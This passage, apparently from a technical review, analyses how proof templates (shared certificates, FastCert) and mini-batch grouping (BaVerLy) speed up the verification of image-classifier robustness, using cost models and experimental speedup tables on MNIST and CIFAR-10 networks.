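Splitting alone can also make bounds faster to compute, because each problem after the split involves fewer layers of constraints. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compare BaVerLy with MIPVerify, which does not split the network. They report no version of BaVerLy that splits the network but verifies each ball separately, so their speedups over MIPVerify combine the effects of splitting and grouping.

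### Joining the balls at the input

The earlier test in which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen enclosed each group in a box at the input does not measure the effect of the "or" constraints alone, although it was meant to show their value. The variant they tested, which proved at most two balls robust in ten hours, also joined the balls at a different layer and did no refinement.

We can rule out the lack of refinement as the main cause. Without refinement, one non-robust ball prevents a proof for its whole group. BaVerLy found only three non-robust balls among the 98 correctly classified images, and its groups on this network contained at most eight balls. If the variant used the same limit, those three balls could have prevented proofs for at most 24 images, but the variant processed at least 72 images without proving them robust.

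Most of the failures must therefore have come from counterexamples in the space between the balls. When the joint problem starts at the input, every counterexample is a real image that the network misclassifies. But an image that lies in the bounding box and outside every ball is irrelevant to the queries.

Either of BaVerLy's other two changes might have fixed this. Using the "or" constraints at the input would eliminate false alarms, because an ε-ball is already a box there. But the bounds at every layer would then have to cover the whole group, which could leave many more neurons unstable. A bounding box at the split layer would keep the early bounds separate but still include points between the balls. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do not report testing either combination, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the exact union and how much from joining the balls later.

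## How the saving depends on the number of inputs

Templates take time to build, so they save time overall only if enough queries use them. BaVerLy needs almost no preparation, but it also takes less time per image on a larger set. With both methods, the saving per query levels off because the verifier still has to do part of the work separately for each query.

### A cost model for templates

Fischer and colleagues give a formula for the speedup, which Das and colleagues restate in a simpler form. It uses these quantities:

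- L is the number of layers in the network, and k is the layer where the templates sit.
- r is the number of queries, and m is the number of templates.
- ν is the time the verifier takes to carry one query through one layer.
- λ is the time it takes to build one template, as a multiple of the time Lν for one full query.
- η is the time it takes to compare a query with one template.
- ρ is the match rate.

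Without templates, r queries take r·L·ν. With templates, the total has three parts:

1. Building the templates takes λ·m·L·ν.
2. Every query goes through the first k layers, and the verifier compares it with the templates. This takes r·(k·ν + η·m).
3. The queries that match nothing, a share of 1 − ρ, go through the remaining layers. This takes r·(1 − ρ)·(L − k)·ν.

Adding these up and dividing by r·L·ν gives the time with templates as a fraction of the time without them. The speedup is the inverse of that fraction:

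speedup = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

The last term is the work the verifier skips when queries match templates. The two terms before it are the extra work of building the templates and comparing queries with them.

Suppose a network has ten layers, with one template after layer 4 that matches 80% of queries. Each match skips the remaining six layers, so the last term is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Suppose also that building the template takes the same time as 40 queries and that comparing takes almost no time.

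| Queries | Preparation, λm/r | Time relative to no templates | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.528 | 1.89 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.52 | 1.92 |

With 50 queries the template makes verification slower. Going from 500 queries to 5,000 increases the saving a little, and going beyond 5,000 adds almost nothing.

The speedup has a ceiling because only the preparation term contains r. The verifier must still take each query to layer k, compare it with the templates, and analyse it fully if it doesn't match. Even if every query matched and comparisons took no time, the speedup could not exceed L/k. Raising the ceiling requires an earlier layer, a higher match rate or quicker comparisons. Fischer and colleagues point out that these goals conflict, because queries match less often at early layers, and extra templates raise the match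 rate but take longer to check.

The figure of 40 queries per template is realistic. For the patch experiments on MNIST, Fischer and colleagues calculated an ideal speedup at layer 2 of 2.51 with the time spent on templates included and 2.90 with it excluded. The difference between 1/2.51 and 1/2.90 is about 0.054, so the time spent on templates is about 5.4% of the time it takes to verify all 729 queries without them, or the time for 39 queries. The same calculation for the other three layers gives between 35 and 37 queries.

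Das and colleagues later ran up to 75,000 queries per image, about a hundred times as many as in the patch experiments. With that many queries, preparation was a tiny share of the work, but their largest speedup over plain verification was 2.1, close to the 2.0 that Fischer and colleagues had reached with patches. The comparison is rough because the networks and queries differ, but it is consistent with a limit on the speedup that more queries cannot raise.

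### Testing the model

The experiment with templates built from MNIST training images is a good test of the formula. The reported times leave out preparation, and comparing a query with a box is quick, so only the last term matters. With widened boxes after the fourth of five layers, 59.0% of the test images matched at ε = 0.05. Each match skipped one of the five layers, so the predicted speedup is 1 / (1 − 0.59 × 0.2) = 1.13. The measured time fell from 292 to 258 seconds, which is also a speedup of 1.13.

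| Template layer | Templates per class and layer | Queries matched | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7.8% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 25 | 30.5% | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 20.1% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 25 | 59.0% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 and 4 | 25 | 60.6% | 1.22 | 1.21 |

In the last row, 30.5% of the queries stop after layer 3 and skip two layers, and 30.1% stop after layer 4 and skip one. More test images could not raise this speedup much, because even if every query had matched at layer 4, the speedup would have been at most 5/4, or 1.25.

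The time spent on comparisons reduces the speedup from templates with cuts. With 25 of these templates per class at layer 4, 62.7% of the images matched, which should have given a speedup of 1.14, but the measured speedup was 1.08. The difference is about 16 seconds over 10,000 images, or 5.5% of the verification time without templates. A larger test set would not reduce that percentage, because the verifier makes the comparisons for every query.

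The model fits less well where some layers take longer to compute than others. In the seven-layer network of the patch experiments, a template at layer 1 that matched everything should have allowed a speedup of up to 7, but Fischer and colleagues report an ideal speedup of 4.57. The first layer therefore took about 22% of the time instead of one seventh, while layers 2 to 4 took about 12% each. This may be because the first layer takes in 784 pixels and the later ones only 200 neurons. Das and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a constant time per layer is a simplification.

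The experiments with small rotations and changes of contrast and brightness test the preparation term, because the number of queries per image varied from 64 to 1,000. The model matches the first and last rows below if we assume that building the template took 0.37 seconds per image and that each match saved 70% of a query's work. With these same values, it also predicts the two middle rows almost correctly, although we did not use them in the fit.

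| Queries per image | Queries matched | Measured speedup | Speedup from the model | Model without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73.1% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.04 |
| 216 | 91.0% | 2.44 | 2.47 | 2.73 |
| 512 | 94.2% | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.91 |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.95 |

The speedup rose from 1.64 at 64 queries to 2.88, mostly because finer cuts bring a higher match rate. Removing preparation altogether at 64 queries would have raised the speedup only to 2.04. Adding more queries of the same size would not raise the match rate in this way.

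### How many queries repay the preparation

The number of queries needed for templates to break even is the time it took to build them divided by the net time saved per query.

| Templates | Preparation | Saved per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, rotation, contrast and brightness | about 0.37 s | about 25 ms | about 15 |
| One image, 2-by-2 patches, layer 2 | about 0.11 s | about 1.5 ms | about 80 |
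| MNIST training set, widened boxes | each hour | 5.1 ms | about 710,000 |

A template built for one image soon saves more time than it took to build, since each image has at least 64 rotation queries or 729 patch queries. Templates built from a training set saved only 51 seconds over the whole MNIST test set in their best run, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that preparing them takes several hours. At 51 seconds per test set, recovering one hour of preparation would take about 71 test sets, and recovering three hours would take about 2.1 million queries.

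Even with just one hour of preparation counted, the test set would take 13 times as long to verify with templates as without them. The net saving also grows slowly after the break-even point. To keep 90% of the time that templates save, a designer has to run ten times the break-even number of queries. Here that is seven million queries for each hour of preparation, for a speedup of about 1.18.

Searching for each image's critical ε would spread the preparation over more queries, because the templates stay valid when ε changes. But ten queries for each of 10,000 images is still only 100,000 queries. The preparation makes more sense for a fixed network whose owner verifies every new input, because the number of queries then has no limit and the time per query matters more than the total time.

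### Why larger sets help mini-batches

BaVerLy's time per image can be broken down in a similar way. If g is the number of balls in a group, the average time per ball is

a + J(g)/g + q·R

where a is the time to bound one ball up to the split layer, J(g) is the time for the joint problem, q is the share of balls that need refinement and R is the time for one refinement. Grouping shares only the middle term.

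The share q does not depend on the grouping, because a suspect ball would be flagged in any group. So for a given split layer, the number of images in the set does not affect which balls BaVerLy rechecks.

A larger set can reduce J(g)/g in two ways. First, it contains closer neighbours. If a designer has ten images of the digit 3, a group of eight has to include nearly all of them, however much their activation patterns differ. With a thousand images, BaVerLy can choose eight with similar patterns, so fewer neurons are on for some of them and off for others. The evidence for this effect is indirect, since the largest Hamming distance within a group predicted its verification time poorly.

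With more inputs, BaVerLy can also learn which group size works best. In the main experiments it uses groups of at most eight, or four on the larger convolutional networks. Ten images make two or three groups of reasonable size, which is too few to learn anything from, while a thousand make at least 125.

On fully connected networks, the saving is also smaller with few images because BaVerLy verifies one image alone for each candidate split layer. That is four images on the network with five layers of 100 neurons and five on the network with six. This leaves only six or five images to group when there are ten in total, but makes almost no difference when there are a thousand.

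### Learning the group size

A group that is too small shares little work, while one that is too large can have so many unstable neurons that the joint problem takes longer than separate ones would. The best size depends on the network, on ε and on the images, so Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen let BaVerLy find it during the run. They score each group by its velocity:

velocity = balls proved robust in the group / time spent on the group

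The time covers the separate bounds up to the split layer, the joint bounds and the search for counterexamples, but not the refinements. In the earlier run on ten images, the first group had five balls, one of which needed refinement. The verifier proved the other four in 25 units of time, a velocity of 4/25, or 0.16. In the second group, it proved three balls in 23 units, a velocity of 0.13. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen took the idea of velocity from VeeP, an earlier verifier that uses it to decide how to divide a single verification task.

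Leaving out the refinements makes sense, because they would be necessary with any group size. But a ball that needs refinement still lowers its group's velocity, because it reduces the number of balls proved. This would have happened in any group, so it adds noise to the comparison between sizes.

Choosing a size is an example of what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Always using the size with the best average so far could leave a better one untried, while trying every size equally often wastes time on bad ones. BaVerLy uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933:

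1. For each size, keep a bell curve that describes which velocities are plausible given the groups verified so far.
2. Draw one random value from each curve.
3. Use the size with the best draw.
4. Verify a group of that size, and update the curve with its velocity.

Suppose ten groups of four have averaged a velocity of 0.13, and the only group of eight so far reached 0.12. Draws for four stay near 0.13 because its curve is narrow, but the curve for eight is wide enough that BaVerLy will sometimes draw 0.17 and try that size again. If the next few groups of eight are slow, their curve narrows around a low value and BaVerLy rarely picks that size again. The version of the sampling method it uses also gives some preference to sizes whose velocity varies little.

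To learn faster, BaVerLy treats neighbouring group sizes as one option. If the maximum is eight, its options are 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and it requests the larger size in the pair it chooses. The clustering tree may return a smaller group, in which case BaVerLy counts the result towards the group's actual size.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen checked on one network that the velocities of groups of two, four and seven roughly follow bell curves. The standard method also assumes that these curves stay the same throughout the run. But the two researchers expect the remaining images to become less alike as BaVerLy removes groups from the tree, which would make smaller groups better later. A method that gives old results the same weight as new ones would be slow to adapt to this change.

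### Learned sizes against random ones

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured what the learning contributes by comparing BaVerLy with a version that picks group sizes at random. Both versions ran on all 980 test images of the digit 0 at ε = 0.00001, with groups of up to 16.

| MNIST network | Learned sizes (minutes) | Random sizes (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convolutional | 142.6 | 639.7 | 4.5 |
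| Small convolutional | 35.8 | 53.6 | 1.5 |
| Five layers of 100 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 1.6 |

They report an average speedup of 2.5, but it depends heavily on the first row. In the main experiments they limited groups on that row's network to four images. Here the limit was 16, so the random version must often have chosen sizes far above four. The experiment shows that bad group sizes can waste a lot of time and that BaVerLy learns to avoid them. It doesn't show that learning beats a sensible fixed size, such as always using four, because they don't report that comparison.

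### BaVerLy against MIPVerify

The main experiment used five networks and the first 100 test images from each of four classes. BaVerLy and MIPVerify gave the same verification results, and BaVerLy was faster for all 20 combinations of class and network. The table shows the total hours for the four classes.

| Network | ε | MIPVerify (hours) | BaVerLy (hours) | Overall speedup | Range over the classes |
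|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 0.03 | 118.3 | 41.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.05 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 0.03 | 57.2 | 22.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| MNIST, six layers of 100 | 0.03 | 74.8 | 32.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.4 |

The average speedup over the 20 sets was 2.3. The highest was 4.1, for the digit 1 on the five-layer network, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.8 hours.

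Much of the variation in speedup seems to follow the number of non-robust balls, each of which needs its own full check. The average speedup was 1.6 in the five sets where more than a tenth of the correctly classified images were non-robust, and 2.5 in the other 15.

These savings matter to a designer, but exact verification of a full test set is still slow. If all ten digits took as long as these four, verifying 10,000 images on the five-layer network would take MIPVerify about 60 days and BaVerLy about 24.

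### From ten images to a thousand

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also ran BaVerLy on sets of increasing size, from 10 images of one digit to 1,000 (or 980 for the digit 0, which has no more test images). The time per image fell by a factor of up to 4 on the five-layer network, 3.5 on the small convolutional network and 3.3 on the larger one. On all three, 100 images were enough to halve it. Going from 10 to 100 images therefore cut the time per image by about the same proportion as going from 100 to 1,000, and by more in absolute terms.

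However, they ran this test at ε = 0.00001. MNIST images store each pixel in one of 256 grey levels, about 0.004 apart, so a ball this small contains no other image the format can represent. Hardly any neuron can be unstable in such a small ball, and very few balls should need refinement. Nearly all the difficulty then comes from the differences between the images in a group, which a larger set can reduce.

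For a practical ε, we can compare the run with about ten images per class to the main experiment, on the four networks where both used the same ε.

| Network | About 10 per class: MIPVerify and BaVerLy (hours) | Speedup | Speedup with 100 per class | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 31.98 and 11.96 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 6% |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 11.71 and 4.85 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5% |
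| MNIST, six layers of 100 | 18.85 and 11.80 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4.03 and 2.43 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 25% |

The same tenfold increase in the number of inputs doubled the speed at ε = 0.00001, where the balls are nearly points, but raised it by between 5% and 44% at practical values of ε. The results for the smallest balls therefore seem to overstate the benefit of a larger set.

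This is only an estimate, because the smaller sets cover all ten classes while the larger sets cover only the first four. On the six-layer network, where the speedup grew most, 13% of the correctly classified images were non-robust in the small sets and 9% in the large ones. The smaller share of non-robust images could mean fewer refinements, which could account for part of that growth. The earlier test of Hamming distances used all the test images of the digits 0 and 1 at a practical ε of 0.05, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report no MIPVerify time for those sets, so it is unclear whether the speedup keeps rising beyond 100 images of one class.

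The results on small sets also suggest that splitting the network saves BaVerLy time even without grouping. On the five-layer network, BaVerLy ran separately for each class and verified up to four images individually each time, so up to 40 of the 92 correctly classified images were never in a group. At MIPVerify's average of 7.6 minutes an image, those 40 would have taken about five hours, but BaVerLy finished all 92 in 4.85 hours. However, the trials may have happened to pick easy images.

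### Comparing BaVerLy with shared certificates

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compare BaVerLy with the templates of Fischer and colleagues, which they call shared certificates. They report that shared certificates give a speedup of at most 1.21 and prove only 63% of the images robust, while BaVerLy gives a speedup between 1.4 and 2.6 on the mixed sets and a verdict for every image.

The two speedups have different baselines. The figure of 1.21 is relative to DeepZ, which took about 0.03 seconds per image on a network with five layers of 100 neurons. BaVerLy's figures are relative to MIPVerify, which took 7.6 minutes per image on a network of the same size, or roughly 15,000 times as long. The training, the values of ε and the computers differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. BaVerLy's higher speedup does not make it the faster tool, since DeepZ processed 10,000 images in under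 five minutes even without templates.

The speedup of 1.21 is also not the highest that templates have reached. It comes from the experiment with templates built from training images, while templates built for a single image reached 2.9. The choice is reasonable, because Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen picked the experiment closest to their own task, which has one ε-ball per image. It even favors templates, because the 1.21 leaves out the hours of preparation.

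The 63% is DeepZ's result on the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1. Templates probably would not improve it, since Fischer and colleagues saw no template verify a ball that DeepZ could not. But the percentage depends heavily on how the network is trained. Fischer and colleagues trained theirs to be provably robust, and it was both correct and provably robust on 93% of the test images at the same ε.

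A designer who wants exact verdicts could also run DeepZ first and pass only the unproved images to an exact verifier. On the small convolutional network, DeepZ would prove 56 of the 88 correctly classified images robust, probably within seconds or minutes. Grouping would then save little time, because the balls around 19 of the other 32 images are non-robust and need individual checks anyway. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do not report such a run, so it is unclear how much of BaVerLy's advantage comes from images that a faster verifier could have proved.

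## Where grouping saves nothing or costs time

Fischer and colleagues trained all their test networks to be provably robust, and one template per image made verification faster on each network they timed. Das and colleagues then tried a wider range of networks and found that on some, almost no queries matched a template and verification took longer with templates than without. Mini-batches have saved time more consistently. BaVerLy, which uses them, was faster than MIPVerify on every set of images that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report, though on some sets it saved less than a third of the time.

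### Varied queries need a loose template

A template must be unstable at every neuron where any query it contains is unstable. If a query's bounds at a neuron run from −0.2 to 1, the template's bounds must include that range, so they also lie on both sides of zero. One query adds only a few unstable neurons, but a template that covers a thousand queries, each unstable at different neurons, is unstable at all of them.

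The problem continues in later layers. When the verifier uses boxes, a template that contains a query at one layer has bounds at least as wide as the query's at every later layer, so any neuron that is unstable for the query in those layers is also unstable for the template.

Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds on the output, and with enough of them the proof fails. A smaller template can make the proof succeed, but fewer queries fit inside it. The patch experiments showed that several smaller templates don't avoid this trade-off, because each one takes extra time.

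### Joint stability

Das and colleagues measure how much the queries differ in this respect. For a set of queries, a layer with n neurons and a threshold p between 0 and 1, they define

joint stability at p = (number of neurons that are stable in at least a share p of the queries) / n

Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each of four queries makes two of them unstable. The queries could all affect the same two neurons, or each could affect a different pair.

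| Threshold p | Same two neurons each time | A different pair each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

Each query has two unstable neurons, so the queries are equally difficult to verify individually. But a template for all four needs two unstable neurons in the first case and at least eight in the second. Even a template for three of the queries in the second case would need at least six. The steep drop between p = 0.75 and p = 1 is a warning sign that the instability is spread over many neurons.

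The formula counts always-on and always-off neurons together as stable, so it doesn't account for neurons like r in the toy network, which is on for query A and off for query B. For groups of different images, the formula would have to count the two states separately.

### Six ways of training a network

Das and colleagues compared six MNIST networks and six CIFAR-10 networks to see how often templates can work. All had seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons but differed in how they were trained.

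| Training method | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Standard | The network learns from unaltered images |
| PGD | An attack alters each image, and the network learns from the result |
| CPD, a defence against patches | The network learns from computed bounds that cover altered patches |
| SABR | An attack finds a bad input, and the network learns from box bounds on a small region around it |
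| TAPS | Box bounds cover the first part of the network and an attack covers the rest |
| CURE | The training keeps bounds tight for several kinds of perturbation at once |

The experiments used 100 images per network and three kinds of query. The first kind let an attacker set between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels to any values, with 1,000 queries per image. The second covered every position of a 2-by-2 patch. The third, for MNIST only, combined small rotations with changes in contrast and brightness. DeepZ analysed every query, and each image had a single template, built from an ε-ball around it, to match against its queries.

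The match rate varied widely but was consistently higher at later layers than at early ones. At the first layer, joint stability usually fell quickly as p rose, and very few queries matched. Joint stability fell much less at deeper layers. The trends were similar for all three kinds of query.

Grouping probably works badly at the first layer because its neurons take the pixels directly as input. A patch can switch on or off the neurons with large weights where it sits, so patches in the top left and bottom right corners affect different neurons. By a later layer, each neuron depends on a mixture of the whole image, so different patches are more likely to affect the same few neurons, those that were already close to switching.

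The training method affected the number of matches as much as depth did. Standard and PGD training generally gave fewer matches than the other four methods. On MNIST the difference was clearest in the early layers, while on CIFAR-10 it persisted through the whole network. The other four also differed among themselves. At layer 2 on MNIST, about 80% of queries matched on the TAPS network and fewer than 60% on the CPD network.

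### Why standard and PGD training give few matches

PGD training makes errors hard to find but does little to help a verifier prove there are none. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on a larger convolutional network. After PGD training, the MNIST network withstood a strong attack at ε = 0.1 on 98.97% of test images, but a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove it robust on any of the first ten. The same architecture trained on box bounds was provably robust on 98.26% of the test set.

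The difference comes from how fast bounds widen. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that the weighted sums in most layers widened a box by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLUs can undo some of this widening, because a neuron that is off for the whole query outputs zero and passes on no uncertainty. Müller and colleagues found few unstable neurons in networks trained to be provable, and Mao and colleagues report that such networks also have fewer neurons switched on.

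PGD training has no comparable effect. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures how close the computed box comes to the narrowest correct one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Networks trained with PGD scored 0.001 and 0.007, while training on box bounds raised the score substantially.

When bounds widen quickly from layer to layer, fewer queries match a template. The query's shape is already wide when it reaches the template's layer, and the template has to be small because its own bounds will widen further before the output.

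A designer is unlikely to change the training method just to make verification faster, because provable training reduces accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the PGD-trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly. The best provably trained network classified 78.82% correctly, and the one trained with plain box bounds classified 67.49%.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen trained all their networks with PGD, so BaVerLy's speedups come from the kind of network where templates tend to match poorly. BaVerLy needs no containment, and its solver handles unstable neurons exactly. Nobody has timed it on networks trained to be provable, which have fewer unstable neurons and so leave less exact verification time to save.

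### Stable neurons without matches

High joint stability does not guarantee matches. The two CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier, one with standard training and one with PGD training, had mostly stable neurons in their early layers but few matches there. Queries A and B also have 100% joint stability after layer 1, although neither query's box contains the other's.

Templates can also match many queries even when joint stability is low. On the MNIST network trained with CURE, joint stability fell at the strictest thresholds, yet between 60% and 80% of queries matched from layer 2 onward. Low stability at p = 1 means only that a template for nearly all the queries would need many unstable neurons. A template that leaves out the most unusual fifth of the queries may avoid most of that instability and still save time.

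Joint stability is therefore more useful for explaining a poor match rate than for predicting a good one. Computing it also takes a lot of work, because the verifier has to analyse every query up to the layer in question, and by then it could have compared each query with a template instead.

### Deciding whether to use templates

Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that makes this comparison on a small sample before the main run. Rearranging the speedup formula of the earlier cost model gives the match rate that templates must exceed to save time:

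minimum match rate = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) × L/(L − k)

The bracketed terms are the two kinds of extra work, as a share of the time without templates. The fraction L/(L − k) grows as the template's layer k gets deeper, because a match at a later layer skips less of the analysis. Suppose a network has seven layers, preparation takes negligible time, and comparing a query with the template takes 5% as long as analysing it in full. A template at layer 2 then saves time if more than 7% of queries match, and one at layer 6 if more than 35% do.

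For each image, FastCert works as follows:

1. Choose the candidate layers, leaving out any where even a perfect match rate would save nothing.
2. At each candidate layer, build sets of one, two and four templates.
3. Take 200 sample queries, analyse them up to that layer and count how many match each set.
4. Discard every set whose match rate is below the minimum. Of the sets that remain at a layer, keep the one with the most matches.
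5. If no set remains at any layer, verify the image without templates.

Das and colleagues chose 200 queries because smaller samples gave unstable estimates, while larger ones rarely changed which layers passed the test. For one image on a CPD network, FastCert placed two templates at each of layers 2 and 3, and one at each of layers 4 and 5.

The test evaluates each layer separately, which can overstate the value of a later template. In the main run, only queries that missed every earlier template reach that template, and those are likely to be the hardest to match. FastCert also chooses the number of templates by match rate, not by time, although an extra template can add matches and still take more time than it saves.

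### Forty-eight configurations

The main experiment used queries about few-pixel attacks, in which an attacker may set any three pixels to any values. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check separately. Two existing tools, Calzone and CoVerD, choose larger sets of pixels so that every set of three lies inside at least one of them. A proof for a larger set covers every smaller set inside it. The larger sets sometimes contain more than 100 pixels, so these queries vary much more than queries about patches do.

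Das and colleagues ran 75,000 queries on each of ten images per network. They compared three approaches: no templates, FastCert, and the fixed choice used by Fischer and colleagues, which puts one template at each of layers 2 and 3. They tested 48 configurations, combining twelve networks, two verifiers (DeepZ and plain boxes) and two sources of queries. The table shows the results for DeepZ with queries from Calzone.

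| Network | Queries proved | Matched, fixed | Matched, FastCert | Speedup, fixed | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CPD, medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, CPD, large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, CPD, convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
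| MNIST, standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD, medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD, large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD, convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

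The match rates here are probably shares of the provable queries. They cannot be shares of all queries, because a match proves the query, and on the CURE network for MNIST the match rate was 85.3% while only 44.5% of queries were proved.

Fixed templates made verification slower in 19 of the 48 configurations, by 10.1% on average and by up to 14%. The extra time must have gone into comparisons with the templates, since the work of building them was spread over 75,000 queries per image. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, DeepZ took about 6.8 milliseconds per query without templates, and the fixed templates added about 0.75 milliseconds without matching anything.

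FastCert was slower than verification without templates in only seven configurations, by 1.6% on average and 4% at most. The averages of 10.1% and 1.6% cover different configurations, so they are not directly comparable. In the 19 configurations where fixed templates lost time, FastCert was on average about 2% faster than verification without templates.

FastCert was faster than fixed templates in 46 configurations, equal in one and slightly slower in one, with an average speedup of 1.13x. The best speedup over using no templates was 2.10x, on the large CPD network for MNIST.

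The large gains came from a few networks. Averaged over both verifiers and both sources of queries, FastCert made verification 1.85 times as fast on the large CPD networks and 1.36 times as fast on the medium ones, but only 1.06 times as fast on the other eight networks. These include all the networks with standard, PGD and CURE training, as well as the convolutional ones.

A better choice of layer can produce many more matches without saving much time. On the MNIST network trained with PGD, fixed templates at layers 2 and 3 matched 0.5% of queries, while FastCert matched 88.7%, presumably by using later layers. But the speedup was only 1.17, so each match saved less than a fifth of a query's work on average.

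The time saved depends on the verifier as well as the network. On the MNIST network with standard training, FastCert had a speedup of 1.34 with DeepZ. With plain boxes on the same network, fixed templates matched nothing and FastCert switched templates off, even though boxes could prove 89.7% of the queries.

FastCert's preparation was a tiny part of this workload, because its 200 sample queries were under 0.3% of the 75,000 total. An MNIST image has only 729 patch queries, so 200 samples would be more than a quarter of them. FastCert would also have to build seven templates at each candidate layer, and in the earlier experiments one template took about as long to build as 40 patch queries took to verify. With so few queries, testing whether templates help could take more time than the templates would save.

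Das and colleagues left networks trained with SABR and TAPS out of this experiment because DeepZ and boxes could prove far fewer few-pixel queries on them. SABR and TAPS had both given high match rates in the comparison of training methods, so a network that suits templates for one kind of query may not suit them for another.

In both experiments, each template had to match only altered versions of a single image. Das and colleagues leave the extension to several images for future work. Matches should be rarer with several images, as they were for the templates that Fischer and colleagues built from a training set.

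### Convolutional layers

Fischer and colleagues expected templates to work poorly on convolutional networks, because a query can fit inside a template only if the template has some width at every neuron where the query has any. If the two start from different pixels, their effects have to spread through the network before the template can cover the query. A fully connected layer can spread them to all its neurons at once, but this takes several convolutional layers, because each neuron in them receives input from only a small neighbourhood.

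A template built from an ε-ball around the whole image has width everywhere, but the width may be too small for a patch to fit. If a neuron averages a 3-by-3 window of pixels, a 2-by-2 patch inside the window covers four of the nine pixels and can move the average by up to 4/9, or about 0.44. A ball with ε = 0.1 can move the average by only 0.1, so the patch does not fit. The patch in the earlier example fitted because the neuron there averaged 100 pixels.

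Adding more of these layers reduces the patch's effect slowly. The patch can still change some neuron's value by 0.31 after a second layer of 3-by-3 averages and by 0.23 after a third, while the ball's effect stays at 0.1. The patch's effect falls below 0.1 only at the ninth layer. Real networks have learned weights and often shrink the image between layers, which speeds up the mixing, but the first layers are still a poor place for a template.

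Templates can therefore be used only late in a convolutional network, when most of the work is done. In tests by Das and colleagues using boxes and queries from CoVerD, FastCert matched 91.7% of queries on the CIFAR-10 version of the convolutional CPD network, but verification was only 1% faster. Across all eight configurations with convolutional networks, the speedup was between 1.00 and 1.08.

BaVerLy also joins the balls only after the last convolutional layer. It still saved time on every convolutional network, because enough of the exact verifier's work came after that layer and could be shared or split off.

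### Non-robust images in a mini-batch

BaVerLy's speedup tended to be lower where more balls were non-robust. Results from Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen show this pattern for single classes.

| Network | Class | Robust, of those correctly classified | MIPVerify (hours) | BaVerLy (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 1 | 96 of 100 | 23.63 | 5.75 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 0 | 96 of 98 | 13.87 | 4.92 | 2.8 |
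| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 3 | 78 of 93 | 10.88 | 6.23 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 2 | 79 of 90 | 8.80 | 5.70 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 1 | 98 of 100 | 2.30 | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0 | 95 of 98 | 2.04 | 1.36 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 2 | 78 of 91 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2 | 31 of 31 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 2.0 |

The pattern has exceptions. On the small convolutional network, nearly all the 0s were robust, but BaVerLy was only 1.5 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, all 31 correctly classified images of class 2 were robust, but BaVerLy was only twice as fast.

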